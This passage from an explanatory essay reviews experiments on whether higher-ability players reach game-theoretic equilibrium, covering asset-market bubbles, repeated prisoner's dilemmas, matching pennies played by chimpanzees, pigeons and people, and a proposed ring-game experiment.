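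The researchers also selected partly for depth of reasoning itself, because a guess in a one-round beauty contest counted for a sixth of each person's score. This probably mattered little, as 83 per cent of the high scorers would still have qualified if both guessing games had been left out.

The size of the effect may depend on the trading rules. In the Berlin markets, all trades in a period had the same price. *Trading Institutions in Experimental Asset Markets* (2024) reports that bubbles are significantly smaller under such rules than in a double auction, where traders can trade at different prices throughout a period. Both Berlin groups used the same rules, so the rules do not explain the difference between them, but able traders might find it harder to prevent bubbles in a double auction.

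### Cooperation that lasts

Higher-ability groups also sustained cooperation better in a series of repeated games. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave students at the University of Warwick a Raven's test and invited high and low scorers to separate sessions, without telling them how they had been sorted. The 792 participants included some in mixed sessions or sessions sorted by personality.

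The main game was the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperated earned 48 points each, and two who defected earned 25 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12. After each round, there was a 75 per cent chance of another round with the same partner. When a game ended, players started again with someone new.

High and low scorers cooperated at similar rates in the first few games. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the high scorers' sessions but stayed at about 40 per cent in the low scorers'. Greater generosity alone does not explain this difference, because when the chance of another round was only 50 per cent, both groups cooperated little, except in one unusual session of high scorers.

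The repeated game has more than one equilibrium, so whether ability brought these groups closer to equilibrium depends on which one is meant. Suppose Ann's partner cooperates until she defects, then defects in every later round. If the game has a 75 per cent chance of continuing after each round, Ann can expect 192 points if she always cooperates and 125 if she always defects, so two players with her partner's strategy are in equilibrium. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium.

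With a 50 per cent chance of continuing, cooperation is still an equilibrium, worth 96 points against 75 for defecting, but it is riskier. Ann loses 13 points by opening with cooperation if her partner always defects. She can expect to gain from it if she thinks the chance of a cooperative partner is above 16 per cent in the longer game, or above 38 per cent in this shorter one.

Extra steps of reasoning don't move a player from one equilibrium to the other. Ann's best response is to defect if her partner always defects and to cooperate if he cooperates conditionally. Thinking about how he would respond to her leads her to the same choice in each case. Ability must therefore have affected cooperation in some other way.

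Proto and colleagues trace much of the difference to lapses. Low scorers were more likely than high scorers to defect right after a round in which both players had cooperated. Defecting gained them 2 points immediately but put future cooperation at risk. The researchers compare these lapses to goal neglect, in which people can state a rule but fail to follow it. Ability made no significant difference to such lapses in two other games where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain.

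The high scorers also chose better strategies. In the last five games, about 87 per cent of them used a strategy that earned the most against the others in their session, compared with 53 per cent of low scorers. About 44 per cent of low scorers seemed to always defect, although conditional cooperation would have earned 28 per cent more even in their own sessions. High scorers decided faster and so played more games, but they still earned more than groups of low scorers with the same experience.

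In some games, more able players move further from the textbook equilibrium. Proto and colleagues cite a trust game by Burks and colleagues, in which one player can transfer money to another, who can then send some back. If both care only about their own earnings, the second player should return nothing, so the first should transfer nothing. A player can work this out in two steps, yet people with higher IQ scores transferred more. They may have expected to get something back, since more able second players returned more after a generous transfer.

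### Chimpanzees and the mixed equilibrium

A comparison between species appears to show that cleverer players can be further from equilibrium. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014), pairs of chimpanzees played three versions of matching pennies for food, choosing the left or right side of a touchscreen instead of Heads or Tails.

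The versions differed in how much the matcher won for a match on each side. If a match on Left wins four times as much as one on Right, for example, the mismatcher must choose Right 80 per cent of the time to leave the matcher no reason to prefer either side. At equilibrium, mismatchers in the three versions choose Right 50, 75 and 80 per cent of the time, and the chimpanzees chose it 50, 73 and 79 per cent of the time.

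People played only the third version. Their choice rates were 13.5 percentage points from equilibrium on average, compared with 2 points for the chimpanzees. The gap remained when the researchers compared only each group's first 400 rounds. They suggest that chimpanzees may have kept a talent for tracking opponents that humans lost as language developed.

This does not show that shallow reasoning leads to equilibrium in general. In matching pennies, steps of reasoning run in a circle, so there is no reason to expect extra steps to help. Adjusting to the opponent's past choices, however, can bring average play close to equilibrium. The chimpanzees responded more strongly than people to recent choices, although the researchers left a quarter of the chimpanzee sessions out of that analysis because the animals strongly favoured one side of the screen.

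The chimpanzees also weren't at equilibrium in every sense. Their next choice was easier to predict than a person's from their role and their opponents' recent choices. At an exact mixed equilibrium, those recent choices wouldn't help predict the next one. The chimpanzees' average choice rates were closer to equilibrium than people's, but their sequences of choices may not have been closer.

Pigeons are the strongest objection to the idea that chimpanzees have a special talent for reaching equilibrium. In *Like chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), pigeons (Columba livia domestica) match and Nash equilibrate*, Hachiga, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) gave pairs of pigeons the same games, and they reached equilibrium too. The birds followed the matching law, dividing their choices between two options in proportion to the rewards each had produced. When an animal does this, both options give it the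 same average reward per choice. If both players do this, they are at the mixed equilibrium without either having thought about the other.

The samples are also small and differ in other ways. An account from Caltech, where some of the researchers worked, describes six chimpanzees, 16 Japanese students and 12 men from Bossou in Guinea. It gives the chimpanzees' extra training as a possible explanation. The chimpanzees played against their own mother or child, while the people played against strangers. Pay is a less likely explanation, because the Japanese students received none and the men in Bossou had strong incentives, but both groups played similarly.

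Human performance may also depend on the payoffs. *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* describes work by Goeree and Holt in which people played close to equilibrium when payoffs were symmetric, but favoured the option with their own largest prize when payoffs were asymmetric.

The thesis *Game Theory Metrics of Human Choice Behavior* repeated the human part of the experiment and again found that people missed the equilibrium. They tended to switch after a win and stay after a loss, as if luck had to change. The author argues that this reflects greater cognitive ability because people are looking for a strategy. Looking for patterns may well take ability, but believing that luck must change is a mistake. The thesis therefore gives little reason to think that more able people would do worse.

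People may have an advantage over other primates in games where players need to coordinate. Brosnan, Price and colleagues compared them in a repeated game with two equilibria, each favouring a different player, and only the people played both equilibria.

### What else could explain the differences

High-scoring groups may simply have understood the rules better. This is the most likely explanation for the asset market results, and Bosch-Rosa and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which clearer instructions shrank the bubbles, including one that described the asset as stock in a gold mine that would run out. Other researchers argue that the design steered prices towards the fundamental value without making traders less confused. In the beauty contest, high and low scorers made similar first guesses, which suggests that high scorers did not begin with a much better grasp of the game. Researchers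 could test the explanation directly by teaching low scorers the rules thoroughly and checking whether the gap disappeared.

Skill with numbers could also explain the results, especially in the markets, since all the Berlin tests involve arithmetic. It is less likely to explain the other results because Raven's test uses only visual patterns, though people who do well on it may also be good with numbers.

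Patience could matter in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation means giving up a small gain now, but even quite impatient people should value later rewards that are only minutes away. Gill and Prowse gave 270 of their beauty contest participants a personality questionnaire. A combined score for conscientiousness, persistence and concern for future consequences had no significant effect on guesses. Agreeable and emotionally stable people guessed lower, but allowing for personality did not change the estimated effect of ability.

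High scorers may also behave differently because they know that the others are able. The best check on this comes from the markets, where Bosch-Rosa and colleagues told six groups of high scorers that everyone had scored above average and told the other three groups nothing. Prices stayed close to fundamental value in all nine. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that revealing players' intelligence reduced cooperation, because more intelligent players had less trust in partners of lower ability.

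### The missing experiment on a ring

None of these studies sorted players by ability in a ring-shaped game such as the Mod Game, where ability and depth of reasoning could have quite different effects. Suppose groups of high and low scorers reasoned as deeply as in Gill and Prowse's beauty contest, taking 1.97 and 1.63 steps from the last round's most popular number. If each step moved them one number, high scorers would circle the 24 numbers in about 12 rounds and low scorers in about 15. Both groups would cycle, and experimenters would need many groups to detect such a small difference in speed.

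High scorers might instead discover leapfrogging, the most profitable way for a group to play. Only half of the group moves each round, so the average hop is one. Proto and colleagues found that high scorers were better at taking turns in a game where this shared the rewards fairly, so they might also find leapfrogging easier. Their hops could then be shorter than low scorers' hops, and anyone who used hop length to measure depth of reasoning would wrongly conclude that they reasoned less deeply.

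Experimenters could separate these effects by also running the game with zero-sum scoring, where leapfrogging cannot raise the group's total, and by measuring each player's depth of reasoning in a different game. The strongest evidence for the driving view would be low scorers settling down while high scorers kept circling. If high scorers spread their choices evenly and unpredictably around the ring while low scorers circled, that would support the damping view.
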